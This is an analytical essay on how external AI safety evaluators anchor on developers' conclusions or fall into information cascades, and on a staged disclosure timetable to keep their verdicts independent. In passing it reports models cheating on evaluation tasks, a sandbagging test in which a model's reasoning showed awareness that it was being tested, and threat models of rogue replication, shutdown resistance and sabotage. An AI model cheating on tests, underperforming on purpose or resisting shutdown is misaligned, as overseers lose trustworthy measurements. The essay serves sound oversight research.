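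Most of the experts had also served on the previous panel, and the institute had published that panel's average grades. Those experts could therefore know how the group had graded each company about six months earlier. The earlier grades might work like the feedback in a Delphi study, although the institute doesn't report whether anyone consulted them.

### Five evaluators who read the same report

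A private first round keeps the experts from influencing each other, but it doesn't remove the influence of a conclusion they all read before they started.

Suppose a model can solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks, but the developer elicited its abilities poorly and reported 20%. Five outside evaluators run their own tests and get 32%, 36%, 40%, 48% and 56%. They then join a two-round Delphi study. In one version, none of them has seen the developer's figure. In the other, all five read it beforehand, and each reports the midpoint between that figure and their own result. In both versions, everyone moves halfway to the group's median in the second round.

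| | Developer's figure withheld | Developer's figure read first |
|---|---|---|
| First-round answers | 32, 36, 40, 48, 56 | 26, 28, 30, 34, 38 |
| Second-round answers | 36, 38, 40, 44, 48 | 28, 29, 30, 32, 34 |
| Final median | 40% | 30% |
| Final gap between highest and lowest | 12 points | 6 points |

The evaluators in the second version followed every rule of the method. They answered alone and anonymously, and no senior colleague dominated. But their final median is 10 points too low, and none of them ended above 34%. Their answers are also closer together than the first group's, so a reader who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would trust the wrong panel. Adding more evaluators would not solve the problem, for the same reason that averaging many informed reports doesn't remove the developer's error.

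Keeping the developer's figure from only one evaluator has limited benefit. If the evaluator who measured 48% had not seen it, the first-round answers would be 26%, 28%, 30%, 38% and 48%. The median would still be 30%, and in Helmer's version the coordinator would invite that evaluator to defend the 48% answer or reconsider it.

That defence might correct the panel's estimate if it included a fact the others could check. For example, the evaluator might write that the developer's testing software deletes the model's notes during long tasks, which would explain the low figure. If the other four checked this and stopped relying on the developer's 20%, they could return to their own results, and the median would rise to 40%. This would work only if they had kept those results separate from the answers they reported, as in staged disclosure. A number in the summary without a reason would probably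 not have changed their answers.

The same problem arises with lists of dangers. Linstone and Turoff describe a 1964 forecasting study in which the experts first suggested possible developments themselves and then estimated when each would happen. An AI panel could start the same way, with each evaluator listing dangers before opening the developer's risk report. If all five read the report first and it leaves out a danger, the coordinator can circulate that danger only if at least one of them still thinks of it.

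## Information cascades and the order in which reviewers speak

Outside reviews of an AI model, unlike the first-round answers in a Delphi study, usually appear one after another, so later reviewers can see what earlier ones concluded. This can produce an *information cascade*, in which people follow earlier verdicts regardless of their own evidence. Economists described cascades independently in two 1992 papers, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In both models, cascades form even though people reason correctly and nobody punishes them for dissenting.

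### How two verdicts can silence the rest

Suppose half of all AI models are safe and half are dangerous, and reviewers take turns reporting on one model. Each reviewer runs a private test that gives the right answer two times in three. Each hears the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them, then gives the verdict that is more likely to be correct. A reviewer who finds both verdicts equally likely flips a coin.

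The first reviewer has only a test result to go on and reports it. Suppose that result is "safe". If the second reviewer's test also points to safety, the second reviewer also reports "safe". If the second test points to danger, the two results cancel out and the second reviewer flips a coin.

The third reviewer hears "safe" twice but gets a test result that points to danger. If the model is safe, the first two reviewers both say "safe" 5/9 of the time (2/3 for the first, times 5/6 for the second, who flips a coin if their own test contradicts the first verdict). If the model is dangerous, they both say "safe" 2/9 of the time. The two verdicts therefore favour safety by 2.5 to 1, while the third reviewer's test favours danger by only 2 to 1. The model is still slightly more likely to be safe, so the third reviewer says "safe".

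The fourth reviewer knows that the third would have said "safe" whatever the test showed, so the fourth learns nothing from that verdict. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also says "safe", as does every later reviewer.

| Reviewer | Own test | Earlier verdicts | Chance that the model is safe | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | safe | none | 67% | safe |
| 2nd | safe | 1 safe | 80% | safe |
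| 3rd | danger | 2 safe | 56% | safe |
| 4th | danger | 3 safe | 56% | safe |
| 5th to 11th | danger | 4 to 10 safe | 56% | safe |

All 11 reviewers call this model safe, although nine of the 11 tests point to danger. Someone who saw every test result would put the odds that it is dangerous at 128 to 1.

The first two reviewers agree on the right answer 5/9 of the time and on the wrong one 2/9 of the time. In the remaining 2/9 they disagree, which leaves the third reviewer in the same position as the first. A long sequence of reviewers therefore settles on the right answer about 71% of the time, compared with 67% for a single reviewer. If reviewers worked separately, a majority of three would be right 74% of the time and a majority of 11 about 88%.

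Better tests don't remove the problem. If each test were right 90% of the time, a long sequence of reviewers would still settle on the wrong answer in about 6% of cases, compared with 0.03% for a majority vote of 11 separate reviewers.

Banerjee illustrates the harm with 100 people choosing between two restaurants. Restaurant A is slightly more likely to be the better one, but 99 of the 100 have private information that favours B. The one person who favours A happens to choose first. The second person's information cancels out the first person's, so the second chooses A because it was slightly more likely to be better to begin with, and the other 98 follow. If the second person had gone to B anyway, the third would have learned that the second's information favoured B, and would have chosen B as well. Following was sensible for the second person, but it hid that person's information from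 everyone who chose later. Banerjee calls this harm to others the "herd externality".

### Why reasons and confidence help

A cascade can form because a verdict of "safe" or "dangerous" doesn't reveal how close the decision was. If the reviewers in the example published probabilities, the second would report an 80% chance of safety. The third would report 67% after a danger result or 89% after a safe one, so the others could tell which result the third had got. Eleven reviewers who reported in turn this way would do as well as 11 who worked separately and took a majority vote. Banerjee describes a similar case in which people take turns estimating an unknown average. Because each estimate reveals the information behind it, the estimates converge on the true average.

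A coarse scale brings the problem back. If reviewers can only write "low risk" or "high risk", the third reviewer may write "low risk" whatever their own test shows. METR's phrase "very low" has the same weakness.

Written reasons can be more informative than a probability because they let a later reviewer check whether two verdicts rest on the same data. They also let reviewers agree with a verdict while disclosing doubts about the evidence for it, as METR did in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's section on automated research.

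New public evidence can also end a cascade. A cascade rests on the information of a few early reviewers, however many people have joined it, so a single public finding slightly weaker than one reviewer's test can be enough for the next reviewer to rely on their own test again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the outcomes for a sequence of 1,000 people whose private signals were right 75% of the time. Without public evidence, the sequence ended in the correct cascade 81% of the time. This rose to 86% with an average of one public signal per 1,000 people, and to 98% with an average of ten.

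Bikhchandani and colleagues also show that weak public evidence released before the first decision can leave some people worse off, because it makes the early decisions less informative. A developer's preliminary test result could have the same effect if every outside team read it before starting.

### Laboratory tests

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with two urns. One held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held one "a" and two "b"s, so a single draw pointed to the right urn two times in three. Participants drew a ball privately, then took turns announcing which urn they thought it came from. In the standard version, the earlier guesses leaned far enough one way to make a cascade possible in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41 of them.

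The guesses fitted the theory well, but people can make such guesses without reasoning as the theory assumes. When a person's own draw matches the earlier guesses, following the crowd and following the draw lead to the same guess. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) reports an experiment designed to separate the explanations. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better than correct reasoning about probabilities.

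*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 such experiments, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants, according to an excerpt in *The Wisdom Of Others*. To maximise their earnings, participants should have abandoned their own signal whenever it was more likely wrong than right. On average, they did so only when the odds against it were greater than 2 to 1. When following others would have paid better, participants failed to do so in most cases.

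*Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012) found that this analysis had exaggerated the bias. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the draws that participants happened to get, although the experimenters had set the true reliability in advance. Using the true values and a largely overlapping set of experiments, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues put the switching point at about 1.6 to 1. When people should have followed others, they made the better choice 60% of the time, not 44%, and they earned 87% of what they could have. When they should have followed their own signal, they chose correctly 92% of the time.

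This stubbornness makes the outlook less bleak than the 71% figure suggests. In the example with AI reviewers, the third reviewer faced odds of only 1.25 to 1 against the danger result, so a typical participant would have reported danger. If everyone followed their own test until the odds against it exceeded 2 to 1, a cascade would need a lead of three verdicts and would be right 89% of the time. With the corrected switching point, it would need a lead of only two and would be right 80% of the time. Both figures assume that all reviewers switch at the same point.

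Professional evaluators may be less stubborn than the participants in the urn experiments, who know that earlier guessers had no better information than they do. An outside team knows that the developer has had the model for longer. The experiments also don't resolve the problem that readers may count every follower's verdict as separate evidence.

### Who should speak first

Some institutions ask their junior members to speak first so that senior members can't sway them. In the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, the lesser judges gave their opinions first in capital cases. Courts-martial have traditionally collected votes starting with the most junior officer.

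In the cascade model, if the system is equally likely beforehand to be safe or dangerous and the most reliable reviewer speaks first, everyone else follows, even if that reviewer's advantage is tiny. For example, if the first reviewer is right 67% of the time and the second 66%, the second will repeat the first's conclusion whatever their own result. If they swapped places, both would report their own results. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be best for the least reliable person to decide first, though they doubt that this order would arise on its own.

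*Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) shows that having junior experts speak first is not always best. In their model, experts want to appear well informed and can't prove what their evidence was. An expert whose evidence contradicts a strong prevailing view will expect that evidence to be wrong and hide it to protect their reputation. If several junior experts agree early on, the prevailing view may become strong enough that a more senior expert hides contrary evidence.

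In one example, four reviewers speak in turn. The first two are juniors who are right about 67% of the time (the second very slightly more often than the first), the third is right 75% of the time, and the last and most senior is right 83% of the time. If both juniors say "safe", their combined evidence favours safety by about 4 to 1. The third reviewer's evidence is worth only 3 to 1, so the third says "safe" whatever their own evidence shows. The senior reviewer's evidence is worth 5 to 1, so the senior can still overrule the juniors, but without knowing what the third reviewer found. Over many cases, the group is right 83% of the time, the same as the senior reviewer alone.

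With the last two reviewers swapped, the final answer is right 87% of the time. If the senior reviewer contradicts the juniors, the earlier verdicts nearly balance, so the 75% reviewer can report their own evidence and decide the outcome.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that with five or more experts of nearly equal reputation, no speaking order reveals all the relevant information. Adding better experts can even make the outcome worse, because their verdicts keep more of the others from revealing what they know. Sometimes it is better for everyone to report at the same time.

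A speaking order also does little if people have already revealed their views. According to a 1992 account quoted by Ottaviani and Sørensen, US Supreme Court justices discuss a case in descending order of seniority. They used to vote afterwards in ascending order, largely to protect the junior justices from pressure. But the account says their opening comments now usually indicate how they will vote, so a separate vote is mostly unnecessary. Publishing before the developer likewise does little to protect an AI evaluator who has already read the developer's draft conclusion.

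Another approach is to make an initial group decide without seeing each other's choices. Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, calls these people "guinea pigs". In an earlier version of the paper, Sgroi evaluates the approach for a planner who wants good decisions and for a firm that wants to sell a product that may be worthless. Banerjee likewise shows that hiding earlier choices from the first few people can make a large group better off on average.

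If each reviewer's test is right two times in three, the majority verdict of five blind reviewers would be right 79% of the time. But working blind can make an individual reviewer less accurate. The third reviewer, for instance, would be right 67% of the time when blind and 70% after hearing two verdicts. Evaluators who care about their own record might therefore prefer to see the earlier verdicts, even though readers would be better off if the evaluators worked blind.

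### A chain of AI reviewers

A new AI model may pass from the developer's safety team to its internal reviewers, then to a nonprofit evaluator and a government institute. In the cascade model, this is close to the worst order because the best-informed party goes first. If the developer's tests are right 80% of the time and each later reviewer's tests are right 67% of the time, a "safe" verdict from the developer will lead all three later reviewers to say "safe" too. They will do so even if all three of their own tests point to danger, in which case the four results together make danger twice as likely as safety. A reader who treated the four verdicts as independent would put the chance of safety at 97%, when the verdicts support only 80%.

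The developer necessarily has the model before anyone else, but the others don't have to hear its verdict first. It could keep its conclusion sealed until the nonprofit and the institute had recorded theirs, which would in effect make it the last to speak.

A general belief that AI models are safe can start a cascade before any reviewer has spoken. If 80% of models were safe, a first reviewer whose test pointed to danger would still think the model twice as likely to be safe as dangerous. If reviewers reported whichever answer they thought more likely, the first would say "safe", and so would all the others.

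Safety reviewers should usually object even when the chance of danger is well below 50%, and this changes which mistakes a cascade produces. Suppose they object whenever the chance of danger exceeds 15%. One early objection then makes everyone else object, while two early "safe" verdicts make everyone else say "safe". Over a long sequence of reviews, they clear 14% of the dangerous models and object to 43% of the safe ones. Even with this cautious threshold, later reviewers can't correct early mistakes in either direction.

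Unlike the people in the model, real reviewers often see some of the developer's evidence as well as its verdict, and they publish their reasons. METR raised doubts about Anthropic's warning threshold, which a reviewer caught in a cascade would not have done. Evaluators can also run more tests, whereas each person in the model is given one signal.

That last difference may help less than it seems. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when people have to pay for information, they gather it only until a cascade starts, and those who come later imitate. Testing an AI model takes money and staff time, so an institute that sees three reassuring verdicts may test something else. That might be a sensible use of its budget, but the institute should report that it didn't check those verdicts, because readers could mistake its silence for a fourth reassuring one.

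### Verdicts carried from one version to the next

Evaluators also carry over conclusions from their own earlier work. METR lists nine evaluations covering OpenAI models between March 2023 and June 2026. In August 2025 it found that further incremental development beyond GPT-5 was very unlikely to enable AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or *rogue replication*, in which an AI system obtains the resources to run independently of people and resists shutdown.

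In November 2025, METR evaluated whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, was a low-risk incremental improvement of this kind and concluded that it was. METR "again" found that further development would pose low risk if trends held. OpenAI reached a compatible conclusion in its system card, that the model did not have "High" capability for AI self-improvement.

METR gathered new data that could have overturned the earlier finding, so this was not a cascade. It estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. If the result had been 15 hours, METR would have had difficulty calling the improvement incremental.

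But new measurements can share the errors of earlier ones. METR notes that the uncertainty in its different measurements is highly correlated, largely because it comes from the choice of tasks. When METR removed seven tasks that seemed faulty, the new model's time horizon rose by about 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes, and GPT-5's rose by the same proportion. The faulty tasks had made both models look less capable, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem.

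A series of comparisons can also hide a large total change. The new model's time horizon was about 18% longer than GPT-5's. Ten such steps would multiply it by more than five, even though each reviewer could truthfully call the latest step small. METR guarded against this by projecting the trend six months ahead and comparing the result with the ability it thought the two dangers would require. Its pessimistic projection for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, below the 20 hours it used as a conservative limit.

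In August, METR defined incremental development as an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. It later acknowledged that this definition was circular because it assumed the size of improvement that a forecast is supposed to predict. The November forecast covered a period of time instead, but still assumed no exceptional breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power.

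METR also relied on statements from OpenAI that METR had not verified. For example, OpenAI said that the capabilities METR had measured were consistent with the growth in training computation, and that there was no known evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. These statements resemble the verdicts in the cascade model, because METR learned OpenAI's view without seeing all the data behind it.

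METR could have recorded a first judgement before reading OpenAI's most important answers, because it received an early version of the model on 4 November and the answers on 10 November. It published no separate estimate from those six days. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results, and METR collected its main results after that, having already read the answers. METR did assume, before OpenAI disclosed anything on the point, that OpenAI might have been using similarly capable models internally 60 days earlier.

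The November evaluation was also narrower than the August one. METR had considered whether GPT-5 might sabotage work at an AI company, but it did not fully assess this danger for the new model, partly because a convincing assessment might require much closer work with OpenAI. Someone who reads the evaluations as two "low risk" verdicts could easily assume that METR had checked for sabotage both times.

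A new model version can be a good time to reconsider an old verdict. Bikhchandani and colleagues considered a long sequence of people deciding in turn, with a 5% chance that the right answer changed after the hundredth person. When each person's private signal was right 90% of the time, the group changed its answer more than 9% of the time. This happened because the earlier agreement rested on so little evidence that the possibility of a change was enough to make people consult their own signals again. A reviewer who assumes from the start that a new model is only an incremental improvement has less reason to look at their own evidence again.

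The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, about five weeks after METR's forecast period ended, shows how an inherited method can stop working. Counting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating as success would have raised its time horizon only to about 3 hours 50 minutes, which would not have changed METR's conclusions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same choice determined whether its time horizon appeared to be below the 20-hour limit or far above it.

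## What evaluators need from developers, and when they could receive it

An evaluator who hears nothing from the developer can't anchor on its conclusions, but may test the model so badly that the result is useless. Researchers and government institutes have therefore asked developers to tell evaluators more, and their case is strong. At the start, though, evaluators mostly need technical help. The developer could usually hold back its scores and conclusions until the evaluators have recorded their own verdict.

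### What an uninformed evaluator can miss

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. They argue that more of each would reduce *false negatives*, cases where evaluators fail to detect a dangerous capability. More access would also reduce false alarms, because evaluators could rerun doubtful tests.

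The best evidence concerns the software around a model. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises with *compaction*, which preserves important information from earlier in a task. An outside team that didn't know this could easily underestimate the model.

Suppose a model solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks with compaction and 25% without it, and the developer's policy treats 40% as dangerous. Five outside teams work separately without knowing about compaction, and get 21%, 24%, 25%, 27% and 30%. All five call the model safe. Averaging their results doesn't correct the error, because testing without compaction lowered all of them. Keeping evaluators uninformed can therefore lead them all to make the same error, just as showing them the developer's conclusion can.

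Evaluators also need to see a model's written reasoning, not only its final answers. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead its developer to block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was facing an alignment test. An evaluator who saw only the reassuring answers would have had less reason for caution.

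Information about the developer's own tests can help too. Charnock and colleagues point out that full internal reports may reveal that a developer tested the model only with its safeguards on, which would make it look less dangerous than it would be once someone got around them. Outsiders may also notice blind spots or badly chosen danger thresholds. The AI Security Institute wants regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the company staff most experienced in evaluating the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also want evaluators to know where the training data came from.

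Technical help matters more when time is short. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. A team with five days could spend two of them finding out why the model's tools keep crashing, when the developer may have solved that problem months ago.

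Charnock and colleagues argue mainly from earlier research and current practice, and don't measure how much each kind of information improves an evaluation. The evidence on test setups is good enough to suggest that withholding technical advice from evaluators is a bad idea. The developer's scores would help evaluators interpret and check their own results, so developers can share them after the evaluators have those results.

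### Seven kinds of information

A briefing can mix items that have very different effects on an evaluator.

| What the developer discloses | Cost of withholding it | Risk of seeing it early |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the system and its training | Tests may not match the model that people will use | Some tests may seem unnecessary |
| Elicitation advice | Scores may be far too low | Evaluators may copy flaws in the developer's setup |
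| Raw data, such as test transcripts | Evaluators can't check how the developer ran or scored its tests | A selected sample can mislead |
| Internal scores | Evaluators may not notice that their own setup is faulty | Anchoring, and rechecking only the surprising results |
| Threat framing | Evaluators may miss a danger that only the developer knows about | Evaluators may think of fewer dangers themselves |
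| Safety conclusion | None for testing, but reviewers can't assess the argument | Anchoring, and tests that can only confirm the conclusion |
| Other reviewers' verdicts | Evaluators may duplicate work or miss a warning | An information cascade |

Charnock and colleagues sort information by subject and by level of detail, from minimal to comprehensive. More detailed information does more damage if it leaks, but it doesn't necessarily influence the evaluator more. For the developer's own tests, the minimal level consists of assertions, such as yes or no answers about the results, while the comprehensive level includes full reports and transcripts. A statement that "our tests found nothing dangerous" reveals few trade secrets, but almost all of its content is the developer's conclusion. If the developer instead shared a thousand unscored transcripts, it would reveal far more, but the evaluator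 would judge the results independently. A developer that shares as little as possible for security reasons may therefore share the information most likely to anchor the evaluator.

A developer can reduce this problem by making its assertion after the evaluator has some findings. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. OpenAI could say this only once METR had findings to compare, so the statement presumably came too late to influence METR's first findings.

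Some technical facts also suggest a conclusion. If a developer mentions that it removed virology papers from the training data, a team might skip its virology tests. It would be less likely to do so if the developer also estimated how much the filter missed. Elicitation advice can have the same effect. "Turn on compaction for tasks longer than an hour" is only an instruction, but "Don't bother with long tasks, because the model gives up" includes a conclusion about what the model can do, and an evaluator who follows that advice won't test whether it is true.

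Evaluators have one good reason to see some scores early. They sometimes test a faulty copy of a model without realising it, for example because the company hosting it has changed a setting. *Best Practice*, July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the UK and the US, therefore recommends comparing early results with developers' reported scores. It suggests using the items set aside for exploration, which might number only two to five.

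A test of five tasks would catch only severe faults. Suppose a sound copy of the model solves 80% of ordinary programming tasks and a faulty one solves 50%. If evaluators flagged any copy that solved two or fewer of the five tasks, they would miss half of the faulty copies. If they used 30 tasks and flagged any copy that solved 19 or fewer, they would catch about 95% of the faulty copies and wrongly flag a sound one about 3% of the time. The developer could give evaluators its score on 30 such tasks at the start and withhold its scores on dangerous tasks.

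Deeper access to the model can also make up for some of the information a developer withholds. Charnock and colleagues suggest this for companies that worry about trade secrets, but it would help evaluators stay independent too. For example, an evaluator who can train the model further may bring out hidden abilities without hearing anyone's opinion of them. Such access can't fully replace elicitation advice, and it carries security risks.

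### A 20-day timetable

Blind review and staged disclosure suggest an order in which developers could give evaluators these items. The proposed timetable below borrows from other fields and is untested in AI.

| Working days | What the developer provides | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | A basic description of the model | Approves its methods and a draft report |
| 1–2 | The model, technical facts, elicitation advice, scores on ordinary tasks | Checks that its setup works |
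| 3 | Nothing | Records its own list of threats, its predictions and its danger threshold |
| 4–13 | Answers to technical questions | Tests the model |
| 14 | A sealed copy of its own conclusion | Seals an interim verdict |
| 15 | Raw data and scores, then its list of threats | Records any changes after each item |
| 16 | Its safety conclusion, then other reviewers' verdicts | Records any changes after each item |
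| 17–18 | Answers to further questions | Runs new tests |
| 19–20 | Corrections of factual errors | Publishes its final verdict and the log of changes |

Suppose an institute is testing whether a model could help someone attack water and power systems. On day 3 it lists eight ways the model might help, predicts that the model will complete 20% to 35% of the test tasks, and decides that anything above 40% would be dangerous. The AI Security Institute already hopes to define in advance which results would cross a threshold. Setting the threshold before seeing the developer's conclusion stops an evaluator from adjusting it to fit that conclusion.

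During testing, the institute can still ask the company for help. The staff who know the model best are the most likely to reveal what they think of its safety, so a liaison could pass on written questions and answers and remove any opinions. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing a liaison to save the company time. The institute could publish the exchange so that readers can check whether it revealed a verdict on the model's safety.

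The institute should also decide before day 14 which successes to disqualify, because that choice can halve a result. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers found that the model had cheated on some tasks.

The developer seals its conclusion on day 14 so that it can't adjust it after reading the institute's verdict. The two sides then exchange documents in steps, so that readers of the log can tell whether a change was prompted by raw data or only by the safety conclusion.

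Separate threat lists also allow a rough estimate of how many dangers both sides missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose the developer lists ten dangers and the institute lists eight, with five on both lists. The institute found half of the developer's ten, so its eight are probably about half of all the dangers, which would make 16 in total. The two lists name 13 between them, so about three are missing. The true number missed is probably higher, because obvious dangers tend to appear on both lists. If the institute had read the developer's list first, the overlap would be almost useless for this estimate.

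In the last days, evaluators can test any dangers that only the developer had listed, and the company can correct mistakes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that companies comment at defined points and that auditors document the comments, so that a company can correct errors without quietly influencing the conclusion. Some details in the log could help an attacker. The AI Security Institute describes a post in which its Canadian counterpart argues for withholding such details but otherwise being as open as possible.

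The timetable needs an exception for emergencies. If the developer already knows that the model tries to escape from its test environment, it should warn the institute on day 1, even though the warning will influence the verdict. Similarly, an institute that finds a serious danger on day 6 should report it immediately.

A team with only five days could follow a shorter version, sealing its verdict at the end of day 3 and reading the developer's results on day 4. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with little time can't make much use of extra information, but also suggest that it can partly make up for a short window by helping them interpret their results sooner. Sealing a verdict takes perhaps an hour. The bigger drawback is that the team would have only a day to investigate any disagreement.

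### One blind team and one informed team

The drawback of this timetable is that the institute can't use the developer's results to choose its tests for two weeks, so it may spend days on a danger that the developer has already ruled out with good evidence. A larger organisation could avoid this by splitting its staff into two teams. Both teams would get the model, the technical facts and the elicitation advice on day 1, but only one would get the developer's scores, threat list and conclusion.

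The informed team could repeat the developer's most important tests and look for weaknesses in them, while the blind team worked from its own list of threats. Each team would seal its verdict before the two met. If the blind team reported a 45% success rate and the informed team 25%, they would compare transcripts to find out why. The informed team might know that some of the successes came from a loophole, or it might have stopped looking once its result was close to the developer's.

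A single disagreement between a blind team and one that had seen the developer's conclusion wouldn't prove that the conclusion had influenced anyone, because one team might be better at testing. Assigning staff at random would help, but separating the effect of the briefing from ordinary differences between teams would take many evaluations. Withholding elicitation advice from the blind team would make the comparison worse, because a low score could then come from poor technique.

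Some arrangements for keeping the teams apart already exist for security reasons. The AI Security Institute divides its staff into groups, each with a named list of members and access only to the information it needs. It also uses code names for companies and for each pre-release test. Brundage and colleagues describe *clean teams* in company mergers, whose members can see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. An evaluator could use the same barriers to keep some of its staff from seeing a developer's conclusion.

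The main obstacle is cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at the lowest of their four levels of assurance would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A second full team might nearly double that. It would be cheaper to keep two members of an eight-person team from seeing the developer's conclusions. Those two would write their own threat list and judge the team's unscored transcripts. They could still miss anything their colleagues had failed to test, but they could catch a biased reading of the results.

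### Reading the evidence before the argument

A reviewer of a risk report eventually has to read the developer's argument, but could read the evidence first.

1. Before receiving anything private, the reviewer writes down a rough estimate of the risk and a list of the evidence that would change it.
2. The developer supplies test results, incident records and descriptions of its methods, without saying what it thinks they prove.
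3. The reviewer makes a new estimate as a range of numbers, such as between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200.
4. The reviewer reads the argument with the overall conclusion removed, and notes every step that the evidence doesn't support.
5. The reviewer reads the conclusion, then any internal review, and records each change of mind.

Under this procedure, METR's reviewers would have seen the original answers to Anthropic's survey of 16 employees before the company's summary of them.

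The evidence itself may be one-sided, because a developer writing a report collects material that bears on its own argument. The reviewer's list from step 1 gives some protection. If the list includes records of every monitor failure and the developer supplies only the monitor's average accuracy, the reviewer can see that the failure records are missing. Brundage and colleagues propose randomly sampling a company's logs in the most demanding audits, which would make it even harder for the company to choose what the auditor sees.

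This would take more work than an ordinary review. Some evidence is hard to understand without an explanation, so the developer would have to describe its methods in neutral language. Someone with no part in the verdict would also have to separate the evidence from the argument. Reviewers with only a few days might do better to complete step 1 and then read the report normally, so that they at least have an estimate made before they saw the developer's.

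### What current standards cover

Recent standards for AI evaluation deal in detail with what evaluators should receive, but much less with the order.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods instead of merely checking those the company selected. They also recommend *preregistration*, or recording the questions, measures and criteria for success before the results are known. But in their proposals on access, independence and process, they don't specify when an auditor should first see the developer's conclusion. They also suggest judging audit quality partly by whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If the auditors have all read the same company conclusion, they could agree because they anchored on it, and their agreement would still count as a sign of quality.

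Brundage and colleagues' highest level of assurance comes closer to blind review. Several teams with "no shared dependencies" would verify the company's claims. A strict reading would rule out giving every team the same briefing, though Brundage and colleagues don't say so explicitly. They considered this level infeasible in January 2026 and thought it might become possible in late 2027.

AEF-1 is a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, it recommends that evaluators receive the developer's existing test results and learn of known vulnerabilities where relevant. SecureBio, an evaluator of biological risks that helped write the standard, highlights its rules on access, conflicts of interest, control over analysis, openness about methods, and sensitive information. None of these examples concerns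 when an evaluator should read the developer's results. SecureBio tells readers which versions of a model it tested and how long it had access. It could add one line giving the date it first saw the developer's conclusion.

The international network's guidance of July 2026 calls preregistration best practice but does not mention when evaluators should see the developer's safety conclusion, partly because it covers only automated tests and excludes the interpretation of results. Preregistration can't protect an evaluator who has read the developer's conclusion before writing the plan, because the conclusion might already have influenced which tests the plan includes.

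Charnock and colleagues also report that the EU's Code of Practice requires companies, where appropriate, to give evaluation teams the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), training data and past test results. The provisions they describe cover what the teams should get and for how long, but not in what order. A company that delivered its past test results on day 15 of a 20-day evaluation might still comply, but the EU would need to confirm that.

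European rules may soon give some evaluators far more access. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a draft rule on the European Commission's power to evaluate models would include every level of access that a company gives its own employees. That would make it harder for a company to hide problems, but easier for evaluators to see its conclusions too early. The Commission has also invited experts to a workshop on what independence and qualifications external evaluators should have, and the order of disclosure would be a natural topic there.

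### Limits in practice

Evaluators usually know something about the developer's view before they start. They have read the system cards of earlier models, and a company that asks for tests shortly before a release probably thinks the new model is safe enough to release. Even so, sealing the conclusion can hide the developer's scores, reasons and list of threats, which are the parts most likely to influence particular tests.

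Evaluators could check how well the sealing worked by guessing the developer's main figures when they record their interim verdict. Medical researchers sometimes similarly ask patients in a drug trial whether they think they received the drug or a placebo. If evaluators regularly guess the developer's score to within two or three percentage points, their verdicts are less blind than they appear.

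Embedded evaluators would find it harder to avoid the developer's safety conclusions, because they may read internal messages or talk with the safety team. They could still write down their threat list and predictions before their first day. After that, they would have to avoid certain documents voluntarily, and readers would have to trust that they did. An evaluator who needs full access could leave the blind verdict to a colleague outside the company.

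Staff also move between developers and evaluators. Someone who left a company's safety team last month may already know its draft conclusion, and probably thinks about threats much as their former colleagues do. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before such people audit their old employer, but acknowledge that experts are few and long waits might exclude too many of them. As an alternative, they suggest giving recent employees a narrow technical task and having someone else lead. Under a staged timetable, a recent employee could help with elicitation but not with the threat list or the interim verdict.

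The timetable also assumes that the model and the developer's conclusion are both finished. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during a 20-day evaluation, so that evaluators test a different version from the one the company releases. If the developer is still running its own tests on day 14, it could seal a provisional conclusion and log its own later changes. If it released the model on day 10, the evaluators could finish their tests blind only by avoiding the system card and news coverage of it.
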